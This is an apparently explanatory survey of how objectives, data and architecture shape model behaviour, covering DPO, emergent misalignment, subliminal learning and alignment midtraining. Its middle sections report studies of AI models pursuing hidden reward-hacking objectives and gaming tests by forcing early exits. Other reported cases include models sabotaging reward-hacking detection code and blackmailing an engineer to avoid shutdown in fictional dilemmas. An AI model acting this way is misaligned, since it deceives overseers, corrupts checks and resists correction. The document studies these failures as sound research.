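One can therefore train the chatbot π directly by making this formula fit the human choices. The chatbot's implicit reward for answer y is β · ln(π(y)/π₀(y)). Any two language models with the same vocabulary define such a reward. Christian and colleagues used a version of it to compare Llama with Gemma, with Llama as π and Gemma as π₀. "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairs of models they tried.

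DPO also leaves uncompared answers open. Suppose 75% of people prefer A to B, β = 1, and the starting probabilities are 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C. The loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of A and B differ by ln 3. Both of these chatbots satisfy that exactly:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| First solution | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| Second solution | 30% | 10% | 60% |

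In the second solution, the chatbot has become less likely to give the answer people preferred and three times as likely to give an answer that nobody judged.

Several experiments show that DPO can move towards solutions of the second kind. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) reports that, in an artificial task with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the comparisons. A separate reward model also overrated some missing answers in this task, but reinforcement learning with an explicit KL penalty reduced the damage. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) tracked the combined probability of the preferred and rejected answers and found that it fell gradually during training. The total probability of all other answers must therefore have risen, though some of those answers could be good.

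The extra probability can also go to harmful answers. In *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), DPO training meant to teach models to refuse dangerous requests instead moved probability from the preferred answers to ones with the opposite meaning. This happened when the preferred and rejected answers were too similar, and removing such pairs from the data prevented it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that models trained with DPO and related methods also get worse when they move too far from the starting model, and that the decline follows the formula Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning.

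### Why the two kinds of reward generalize differently

One can also score answers with DPO's implicit reward instead of an explicit reward model. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained both kinds from the same language models with the same data and loss. The prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers expressed agreement in one of four wordings, and the rejected answers expressed disagreement in one of four others. Both kinds of reward model ranked these answers perfectly, even for new prompts. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still got 100% right, but the implicit ones got only about 2%.

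A score of 2% is far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the implicit models had learned something that reversed the ranking. This happened because a training step on one answer also changes the scores of others. An explicit reward is a weighted sum of the internal values that the language model computes for the whole answer. If two answers have similar internal values, as paraphrases often do, raising the score of one also raises the score of the other. An implicit reward depends instead on the probability of each token, and making one token more likely makes its alternatives less likely, including the words a paraphrase would use.

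Razin and colleagues prove a result for a simple case in which answers are single tokens and training changes only the network's last layer, which has a separate list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The DPO loss depends on the difference between the log-probabilities of two answers to the same prompt. The shared normalizing term cancels in that difference, so training changes only the weights of tokens that appear in the comparisons. Two tokens that appear in none of them keep the same probability ratio as before training, so their implicit rewards are equal and the implicit reward model can only guess between them. An explicit reward model can still rank them correctly if the language model's internal representations separate good answers from bad ones.

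Implicit reward models can learn to recognize good answers without learning to write them. Razin and colleagues tested this on a puzzle in which the answer is a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is easy, but finding one is hard. The implicit models recognized correct routes 99.3% of the time but couldn't produce any. This result counts against an earlier explanation for why implicit reward models do worse, which was that they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them.

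With larger models and realistic chat data, explicit reward models did better than implicit ones when the test answers were paraphrases or translations. But when the subject changed from general chat to mathematics or programming, the implicit models did about as well or better.

### A model trained to exploit reward models

A chatbot trained on the scores of these flawed reward models might learn a separate habit for each flaw, or it might learn the more general aim of doing whatever reward models score highly. Both would produce the same answers in training.

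In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) first trained a language model on invented documents about 52 supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these flaws but held a few out, so it had been trained on documents about the held-out flaws but had never been rewarded for exploiting them. Afterwards, the model exploited the held-out flaws too.

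The result fits a general rule, such as "do what reward models are said to like", which the model combined with facts from the documents. Separate habits would not explain it, because the model had no training in the held-out behaviour. Other rules are possible. For example, the model may have learned to behave like the kind of AI system that such documents describe, without pursuing high scores as such. Telling these two rules apart would require cases in which imitating such a system and getting a high score lead to different answers.

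Someone who saw the model exploit a held-out flaw could easily conclude, wrongly, that training had rewarded that particular behaviour. They would be right to conclude more generally that training had rewarded exploiting reward models. But the model could connect that behaviour with exploiting reward models only because the documents had presented all the flaws as things of the same kind. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn such a general aim, but not that ordinary training on a flawed reward model would produce one.

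Marks and colleagues then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model, without saying how they had trained it. Three teams could examine its parameters and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find the objective.

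## Why does training on a narrow task change behaviour on unrelated ones?

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task changes parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. The fine-tuning loss covers only the narrow task, so it doesn't determine how the model's other answers change. For example, training a chatbot to write flawed code can make it recommend crimes, and training it on lists of numbers can make it name a particular animal as its favourite.

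### Insecure code

In 2025 Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw the answer didn't mention. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, and it sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes.

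A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold that excludes garbled text. The share of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48 that Betley and colleagues had fixed in advance.

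The most important control kept the same insecure code in the answers but had users ask for it, for a course on computer security. Training on this version produced little of the broad misalignment, so learning to write insecure code can't be enough to cause it. The two datasets differ in what they imply about the writer. An honest programmer might well give insecure code to a teacher who asks for it, but would rarely slip it to someone who doesn't.

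A toy calculation shows how this could matter. Suppose a model writes as a malicious programmer with probability w and as an honest one otherwise. The malicious programmer gives flawed code half the time and the honest one 1% of the time, so the probability of a flawed answer is

0.5 · w + 0.01 · (1 − w)

Suppose a model writes code as a mixture of two programmers. The malicious one has weight w and writes flawed code 50% of the time, and the honest one has weight 1 − w and does so 1% of the time. With w = 0.01, the probability of flawed code is about 0.015, a loss of 4.2 nats. Training on flawed code can reduce the loss to 0.69 by raising w to 1, which makes the model malicious about everything, or by raising the honest programmer's rate of flawed code to 50%, which changes nothing else. The loss doesn't determine which solution training finds. But if the user asks for flawed code for a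 course, both programmers are equally likely to supply it, so changing w has no effect on the loss.

The control's result has another possible explanation. A chatbot that already follows instructions has less to learn from examples in which the user asks for the flaws, so training might change it less. Nadaf compared the first training step on each dataset in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, using only the sign of each parameter's gradient so that a larger gradient would not produce a larger step. In 69% of 75 groups of unrelated questions, the step based on unrequested flaws did more to favour misaligned answers over aligned ones. The implied intention therefore affected the direction of learning, but the difference between the datasets was only about 7% of the effect they shared.

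That small difference did not carry over to the model's behaviour. After training, models that had seen unrequested flaws gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5 to 8.0% for those that had seen the teaching version. The control is strong evidence about GPT-4o, but the result evidently doesn't hold for every model.

### A character learned in pretraining

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Fine-tuning on incorrect answers in any of them caused broad misalignment, while correct answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

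One explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of writers, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the model's tendency to write as a malicious character, because this makes the bad advice more probable and so lowers the loss. Such a character also behaves badly in other ways, which then appear in the model's answers on other subjects.

Researchers looked for such a character using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes a model's internal values as a combination of a few directions from a set of 2.1 million. They selected the 1,000 directions whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad answers, then added each one to the original model's internal values. One of the strongest, which they call the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Adding it made GPT-4o misaligned,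 and subtracting it from misaligned models made them behave better.

This direction became more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but misalignment didn't appear in the tests until the share reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code. One character doesn't account for all of the behaviour, though. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, and those trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. No single direction reproduced either pattern.

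Another model wrote the bad training answers after being told to be wrong, so they might have carried traces of those instructions. Wang and colleagues therefore also used reinforcement learning to train o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. A grader rewarded incorrect answers with a single number, which carries far less information than a full text. The model still became broadly misaligned, and its written reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona".

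Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar directions in four open models. Adding a single direction to an aligned model produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. They searched a million web documents for text that activated these directions and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. The search shows which text activates the directions, but not that a model trained without such stories would be less susceptible to emergent misalignment.

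Before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct process the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. The differences in the model's activations between the two runs pointed in similar directions for four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect.

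But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have worked only by preventing that learning. Nadaf's reverse test is more convincing. When the directions were added to a model with no harmful fine-tuning, up to 45.4% of its answers were misaligned. This model had already learned to follow instructions, so the test doesn't show that the directions came from pretraining.

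### Loss of earlier training

After pretraining, developers train chatbots to behave well, and further fine-tuning might undo some of that training. The model would then misbehave because it had lost some of its good habits, rather than because it had acquired a malicious character. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some internal directions become less active in misaligned models, and that reactivating them can restore good behaviour. But many of the directions that did this best caused little misalignment when suppressed in the original model.

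In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide further support for this account. They collected people's answers to chemistry questions on a public website and fine-tuned models on either the highest-rated or the lowest-rated answer to each question. Both sets of answers caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-rated answers caused more. Good chemistry answers seem unlikely to suggest a malicious author, but they could still displace earlier training.

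Wang and colleagues' results suggest that loss of safety training is not the whole explanation. They repeated their experiments with a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it had a misalignment score of 7%, from a few narrow faults. After fine-tuning on bad advice, it became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the ordinary version. Fine-tuning could not have removed a habit of refusing from this model, though it could have removed other good habits. Loss of earlier training probably contributes, but the content of the new examples matters too.

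### Why the change spreads

Neither account explains why training doesn't stop at the narrow solution, in which a model gives bad answers on one subject and behaves as before on the rest. One possible reason is that the model represents prompts on different subjects in similar ways. The clearest illustration comes from LoRA, a common method of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and adds a small correction to them. With the simplest kind of LoRA, of rank 1, a layer with weights W and input x outputs

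Wx + (a · x) b

Training adjusts only two lists of numbers, a and b. The correction always points in the direction of b, and a · x sets its size. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a single correction of this kind can cause broad misalignment.

Suppose x has two parts. The first equals 1 when a user asks an assistant something, and the second equals 1 when the subject is code. A coding request is then (1, 1) and any other request is (1, 0). If a starts at zero, gradient descent on coding requests can only make it a multiple of (1, 1), such as (0.5, 0.5). The correction then has size 1 for coding requests and 0.5 for all others. Setting a = (0, 1) would fit the coding examples equally well and leave other requests alone, but gradient descent doesn't find this solution because no training example requires it to.

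Penalizing changes in a model's answers on other subjects can keep the misalignment narrow. Soligo and colleagues obtained narrowly misaligned models this way in 2026, but found the general solution easier to learn and more stable than the narrow one. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) uses similarity to examine whether the spread of misalignment is surprising, given how the original model represents the examples.

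Zhang and colleagues measured this overlap in two 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. They recorded each model's internal values at the end of each prompt before and after fine-tuning, and took the difference as that prompt's shift. Using the 128 main directions of the training prompts' shifts, they could reconstruct the test prompts' shifts with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9, where 1 means an identical direction.

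The test prompts that had most in common with the training prompts before fine-tuning also shifted in the most similar ways. At a middle layer, a curve based on this overlap explained 84% of the variation in how similar the shifts were, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. At the last layer, it explained only 26%. These correlations fit the idea that shared representations spread the change, but they don't establish that cause. They also don't show whether the shared change is harmful, which depends on the training answers.

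### Loss, schedules and predictions

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the misalignment depends on how well a model learns its narrow task. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models and Microsoft's Phi-4 on several sets of bad answers. In most cases, misalignment rose as the training loss fell, roughly in line with the logarithm of the loss. Comparing two datasets can therefore be misleading if the model has learned one more thoroughly.

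They then looked for a way for the model to learn the narrow task equally well with less harm to its behaviour elsewhere. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with different schedules for the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. Some schedules lowered the rate smoothly, some restarted it from a high value, and others raised and lowered it in cycles. They then looked at pairs of runs in which one run had both a lower training loss and a better alignment score than the other, and recorded the largest difference in score among these pairs.

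On the 24 questions from the original research, the largest difference was about 16 points out of 100, but it shrank as the number of questions grew. On a set of questions about harmful behaviour, it fell from 14 points with 24 questions to 1.5 with 320. The apparent improvement was mostly noise from the small sample, and no schedule was clearly better. With all 320 questions, the correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84.

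This is a fairly weak search for alternatives, because it covers one model, one dataset and one kind of change to training. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum of the loss. Soligo and colleagues showed with their narrow models that other solutions exist, but they had to change the training objective to reach them.

The harm was also uneven across questions, and Zhang and colleagues could partly predict where it would occur. They took the model's internal values for each test question before the narrow fine-tuning and measured how strongly these pointed in 150 random directions. A linear model used these measurements to predict each question's alignment score after fine-tuning. It explained 20 to 50% of the variance in scores on questions left out of the fitting, whether the internal values came from the original chatbot or from the pretrained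 model it was built from. According to their slides, typical errors were 3 to 7.5 points smaller than if they had predicted the average score for every question.

This result shows which questions the fine-tuning affects most, but doesn't explain why it affects any of them. Some questions are more likely than others to draw a harmful answer, and a predictor could do fairly well just by identifying them. The misaligned models did tend to score badly on the same questions as the pretrained model, but the average correlation was only about 0.3. Fine-tuning the same model on different narrow datasets also affected the questions differently, so the effects don't depend only on the model before fine-tuning.

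### How robust is the effect?

*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* found emergent misalignment in three model families, in models as small as 0.5 billion parameters, and with both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Up to 99% of the misaligned models' answers were coherent, compared with 67% in earlier work. So the effect isn't limited to GPT-4o or a by-product of incoherent text. It is less certain how easily the effect goes away.

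Wang and colleagues took a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. About 120 examples reduced its misalignment to almost zero. A similar amount of good health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. The misalignment therefore seems shallow.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) show in *An Emergent Mirage* how such a result can mislead. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The first stage caused misalignment, and about 40 safe examples removed most of it. The model then stayed aligned during the second round of risky advice, as if the safe examples had made it immune.

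But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, the second round of risky advice caused misalignment again. They conclude that differences in length largely explain the apparently rapid recovery, and that both misalignment and recovery depend on superficial features of the data. Their evidence is strongest for the apparent immunity to the second round, which clearly disappeared when the lengths were similar. They also did not find the sudden internal change that earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment.

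Rao and colleagues reproduced emergent misalignment themselves, so none of this shows that it is an illusion. Length also may not have affected Wang and colleagues' results, which came from a different model and different data. But a model can use length as a shortcut in any dataset where good answers are long and bad ones are short, and a fair test of recovery has to remove that shortcut.

Scoring adds more uncertainty. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), misalignment rates change substantially when the same answers are scored with a different judge or threshold, and a single overall rate can't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. The paper's benchmark therefore measures eight kinds of bad behaviour separately and compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one.

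### Reward hacking and permission

The experiments so far used examples that researchers had deliberately made bad. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a fault that can arise in ordinary training. Programs often grade a model's solutions to coding tasks, and a model can sometimes pass without solving the task, for example by making the testing program exit early with a signal that all tests have passed.

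Researchers at Anthropic gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that they knew were vulnerable to these tricks. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training, other kinds of misbehaviour increased, although training had not rewarded them. When the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. Later training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

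Wang and colleagues had found a weaker effect. Their model, which had learned to cheat on real coding problems, became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on their main test of misalignment. Both experiments show that reward hacking can spread beyond coding tasks, but they used different models, training and tests, so they don't show how often this happens.

MacDiarmid and colleagues then kept the rewards the same but added a line to the training instructions saying that the tricks were acceptable. The model still cheated in more than 99% of cases, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. It resembles the control with the computer security course, because in both cases the context gives an innocent reason for the same act. In the toy calculation, an honest programmer would also use the tricks if the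 instructions allowed them, so the model can earn the reward without learning to write as a malicious one.

The inoculation line appears in training but not in the later tests, so the model may instead have learned to misbehave when the line is present, and leaving it out hides the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues that common remedies can hide emergent misalignment in this way, and that it returns when the prompt contains certain cues. A convincing test of inoculation therefore has to include prompts that resemble the training instructions.

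### Traits carried by unrelated data

Harmful examples at least have visible faults. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can also acquire a trait from data that seem to have no connection with it, which they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps:

1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
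2. Collect its answers to unrelated requests, such as requests to continue a list of numbers.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on these requests and answers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

Researchers also filter the answers to remove any visible reference to the trait, but the student still becomes more likely to name cats as its favourite animal. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student trained only on numbers replied "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students can pick up related traits as well.

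Cloud and colleagues explained the effect for a teacher and a student that start from the same weights. Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's parameters by a small amount Δ. On an unrelated input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g(x) · Δ, where g(x) again lists how much the output changes with each parameter. To reduce the squared error, gradient descent moves the student's parameters by

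η · (g(x) · Δ) · g(x)

where η is the step size. Multiplying this step by Δ shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

η · (g(x) · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so if the steps are small enough, imitating the teacher on any input moves the student towards the teacher's parameters or leaves it no further away in that direction.

For example, suppose g is (0, 1) for the question about favourite animals and (1, 0.5) for a request for numbers. A teacher that learned the trait through Δ = (0, 1) gives an output 0.5 higher on the number request. With η = 0.1, copying this output changes the student's weights by (0.05, 0.025), which raises its output on the animal question by 0.025. If a student has different starting weights, for which the number request has g = (1, −0.5), copying the same output changes its weights by (0.05, −0.025) and lowers its output on the animal question by 0.025.

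Cloud and colleagues found no such transfer between independently trained models, which suggested that shared starting weights were necessary. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues for the same conclusion. On its account, the link between a trait and the resulting numbers is essentially random, so a student can recover the trait from the numbers only if its internal structure is very similar to the teacher's.

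Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, show that shared weights help a great deal but are not necessary for subliminal learning. They used two families of small open models, Pythia and OLMo, whose versions differ in starting weights, pretraining data or the order of that data. The table gives the share of students that named the teacher's animal with a higher probability than every comparison student, and the median gain among those students in percentage points.

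| What teacher and student shared | Pythia, successful | Pythia, gain | OLMo, successful | OLMo, gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Starting weights, but not data order (Pythia) or data (OLMo) | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data order (Pythia) or data (OLMo), but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Some transfer remained even between Pythia and OLMo, which have different architectures. Transfer was by far the strongest between copies of the same model, and in OLMo, sharing the same data increased it slightly more than sharing the same starting weights. The mathematical argument therefore explains the strong transfer between copies, but the weaker transfer must have another cause.

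The numbers may carry the preference through how often each one appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that had the same frequencies but no other pattern. Between copies of the same model, the random numbers preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer in Pythia by fine-tuning all the weights with plain gradient descent, so the effect can't be only an artefact of LoRA. How the numbers carry the preference is still unknown, but checking training data for visible references to a trait is not enough to keep a model from learning it.

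### Training that spreads good behaviour

If narrow training can spread bad behaviour, it might also spread good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with fictional dilemmas in which an AI system can reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases, averaged over three dilemmas. The table shows the results after further fine-tuning.

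| Training examples | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | about 3% |
| More examples of the same kind (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own (3 million tokens) | about 1% |

The first set of examples showed the right action nearly every time, in situations very like the test, but helped only a little. Adding the reasons helped much more. The last set was less like the test, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. It worked as well with about a twenty-eighth of the text, and gave the best result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test did not improve results on that assessment.

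The answers in the advice dataset had gone through several rounds of improvement, and in the last one Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. Without that round, misbehaviour was 19%. The rewriting could have changed more than the reasons given in the answers, so the comparison doesn't show that moral reasoning was the cause.

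Kutasov and colleagues think the original misbehaviour arose because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations, so in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what pretraining had taught it about AI systems, including stories in which they turn against people. In one test, the model misbehaved more when it was given a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. The benefits of this kind of training persisted through later reinforcement learning.

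The documents a model has already been trained on can also change what it learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on different descriptions of how they should behave, then fine-tuned them all on the same examples, and the models learned different values.

This kind of transfer is unreliable. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a similar experiment with a model about the size of o4-mini. One version trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, another on the same number about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither. All three then learned to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the versions ranked as expected. In most conversational tests, the good and bad documents had similar effects,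 and the three versions behaved alike on average as agents.

The documents about bad behaviour sometimes led to better results than those about good behaviour. OpenAI suggests that training on descriptions of failures may have made them more salient to the model. Anthropic's documents worked better than OpenAI's, perhaps because they described Claude's character in particular and were followed by conversational training, but neither experiment tested this.

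Anthropic has also had mixed results. It trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in very different situations, it misbehaved far more often than its successor, Claude Opus 4.5. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude and other AI systems had shown notable unwanted behaviour, including cyber exploits directed at real people and systems. One reason Lindsey gives for studying what happens inside a model is the need to anticipate how training will shape its alignment.

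## How can one tell whether the objective, the data or the architecture caused a behaviour?

When an image classifier labels white noise "guitar", the cause could be its objective, its training data, its architecture, the optimizer or randomness in training. Studying that network alone can't separate these explanations, because all five affected it. Researchers therefore train several networks that differ in only one respect and compare them.

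### Changing one factor at a time

Suppose researchers train networks with two objectives and two architectures, keeping the data, optimizer and training length the same. They then measure how often each network classifies images by shape when shape and texture conflict. The numbers in this table are invented.

| | Architecture A | Architecture B |
|---|---|---|
| Objective 1 | 20% | 40% |
| Objective 2 | 35% | 55% |

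Moving down either column changes only the objective and adds 15 points, while moving across either row changes only the architecture and adds 20. Someone who had only the top left and bottom right networks would see a difference of 35 points and couldn't tell how much of it came from the objective.

Real effects don't always add up this way. If the bottom right figure were 25%, objective 2 would add 15 points with architecture A and subtract 15 with architecture B. A researcher who averaged the two would conclude that the objective has no effect, and one who tested only architecture A would conclude that objective 2 favours shape. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on another.

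Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023), in *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, found what looks like a real interaction between architecture and training method. They compared ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, and ViT, a transformer, each trained either with labels or with CLIP, a method in which a network learns to match pictures with their captions. The table gives the share of answers that followed shape for the largest versions of these models.

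| | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 41.3% | 57.1% |
| Image-text matching (CLIP) | 67.0% | 58.5% |

Training with CLIP instead of labels adds 25.7 points for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, but only 1.4 for ViT, a transformer. ViT follows shape more than ConvNeXt when both train on labels, but less when both train on captions. These numbers don't isolate the effect of the objective, because the label-trained models learned from ImageNet and the CLIP models from LAION-2B, a far larger collection of captioned pictures. There is also only one network for each combination of architecture and training method, so some of the pattern could be chance.

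### Differences between training runs

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested how much chance matters by fine-tuning the pretrained language model BERT 100 times on natural language inference. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT. On ordinary test examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

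The models were then tested on sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer", which doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66%, with an average of 19%. Someone who had trained only one BERT could have concluded that this training teaches a model to use word order or to ignore it, depending on which model they got.

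Other failures hardly varied between runs. "The senators were helped by the managers" doesn't imply "The senators helped the managers", but no model got more than 4% of such passive sentences right. Chance can't explain a failure that 100 runs share, so the cause must be something they had in common, which could be the data, the objective, the architecture or the pretrained weights.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found similar variation in image classifiers. They trained 50 ResNet-50s on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on a much bigger image dataset. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

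| Test pictures | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The ResNet-50s' scores varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated pictures as on ordinary ones. Picking the run with the best score on ordinary pictures wouldn't help much, because that score was at most weakly related to accuracy on the corrupted pictures. Ten networks for detecting diabetic eye disease also differed more on images from a camera type absent from their training data.

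D'Amour and colleagues use differences between identically trained networks to diagnose the cause of a failure. The networks should all share a fault if the training data favour a misleading cue, but they can differ if the data leave the choice of cue open. A shared fault doesn't show that the data favoured the cue, however. Shah and colleagues' networks consistently learned the simple cue when others fit the labels equally well, so agreement between runs can come from a strong inductive bias rather than from the loss.

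The measured spread also includes noise from the test, since a network can do well because the test happens to contain questions that suit it. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates this noise from real differences between networks, using 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. Test error had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Removing the test noise reduced these to an estimated 0.21 and 2.08. Most of the smaller model's apparent variation would therefore disappear on a large enough test.

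Comparisons between architectures need the same check. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) compares a network that has a symmetry built into its architecture with an ordinary network on a pushing task. The ordinary network got worse at unfamiliar angles, while the network with the built-in symmetry stayed about as accurate. This held across five pairs of networks, each pair with its own random seeds for the data and the optimizer.

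### An untrained network that restores photographs

Networks that restore damaged photographs usually train on large collections of pictures, so it would be natural to credit the data for their success. Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, removed the collection. They took a convolutional network f with random weights θ, gave it a fixed random input z, and adjusted the weights to reproduce a single damaged picture x₀ by minimizing

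‖f(z; θ) − x₀‖²

which is the squared difference between the network's output and the damaged picture. The network has about two million parameters and can eventually reproduce almost any picture, including pure noise. But it fits photographs much faster than noise, so if training stops early the output looks like a clean version of the damaged picture.

The calculation for slow and fast patterns shows why stopping early works. Suppose the picture's main pattern has λ = 1, the noise has λ = 0.01, and the step size is 0.1. After 50 steps, the network has fitted 99.5% of the main pattern (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) but only 5% of the noise. After 5,000 steps, it has fitted 99% of the noise too.

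On nine noisy colour pictures, the method reached 29.2 decibels on a standard measure of image quality, or 31.0 when its outputs were averaged over steps and runs. The best hand-designed method in the comparison reached 31.4. The noisy pictures would score about 20.2, so 29.2 means the squared error fell to about an eighth of its original value.

The untrained network also enlarged small pictures. On one standard set it scored 29.9 decibels, compared with 28.4 for ordinary interpolation and 32.1 for a network trained on many photographs. It achieved about 40% of the trained network's improvement over interpolation without learning from any other picture. The two networks have different architectures, so the comparison gives only a rough estimate of what the data contributed.

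Filling in missing parts of a picture makes the role of the architecture especially clear. The loss counts only the pixels that are present, so if one adjusted the pixels directly, the missing ones would keep their starting values. But the network computes all its pixels from the same weights, so fitting the visible ones also changes the missing ones, and often fills the gap with a plausible texture. When Ulyanov and colleagues changed the architecture but kept the task the same, deeper networks filled gaps better, and adding connections that skip layers made the results much worse.

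A network can contain knowledge about pictures even without training data, because people designed convolutional networks for images. Ulyanov and colleagues describe this bias as handcrafted. *Denoising and Regularization via Exploiting the Structural Bias of Convolutional Generators* (2019) analyses how the architecture controls the speed of fitting, and discusses a much simpler convolutional network with the same bias. The optimizer also matters. In *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019), stochastic gradient descent eventually fitted all the noise, but a version that adds random noise to its steps settled at roughly the picture's own noise level.

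### Labels, captions and generation

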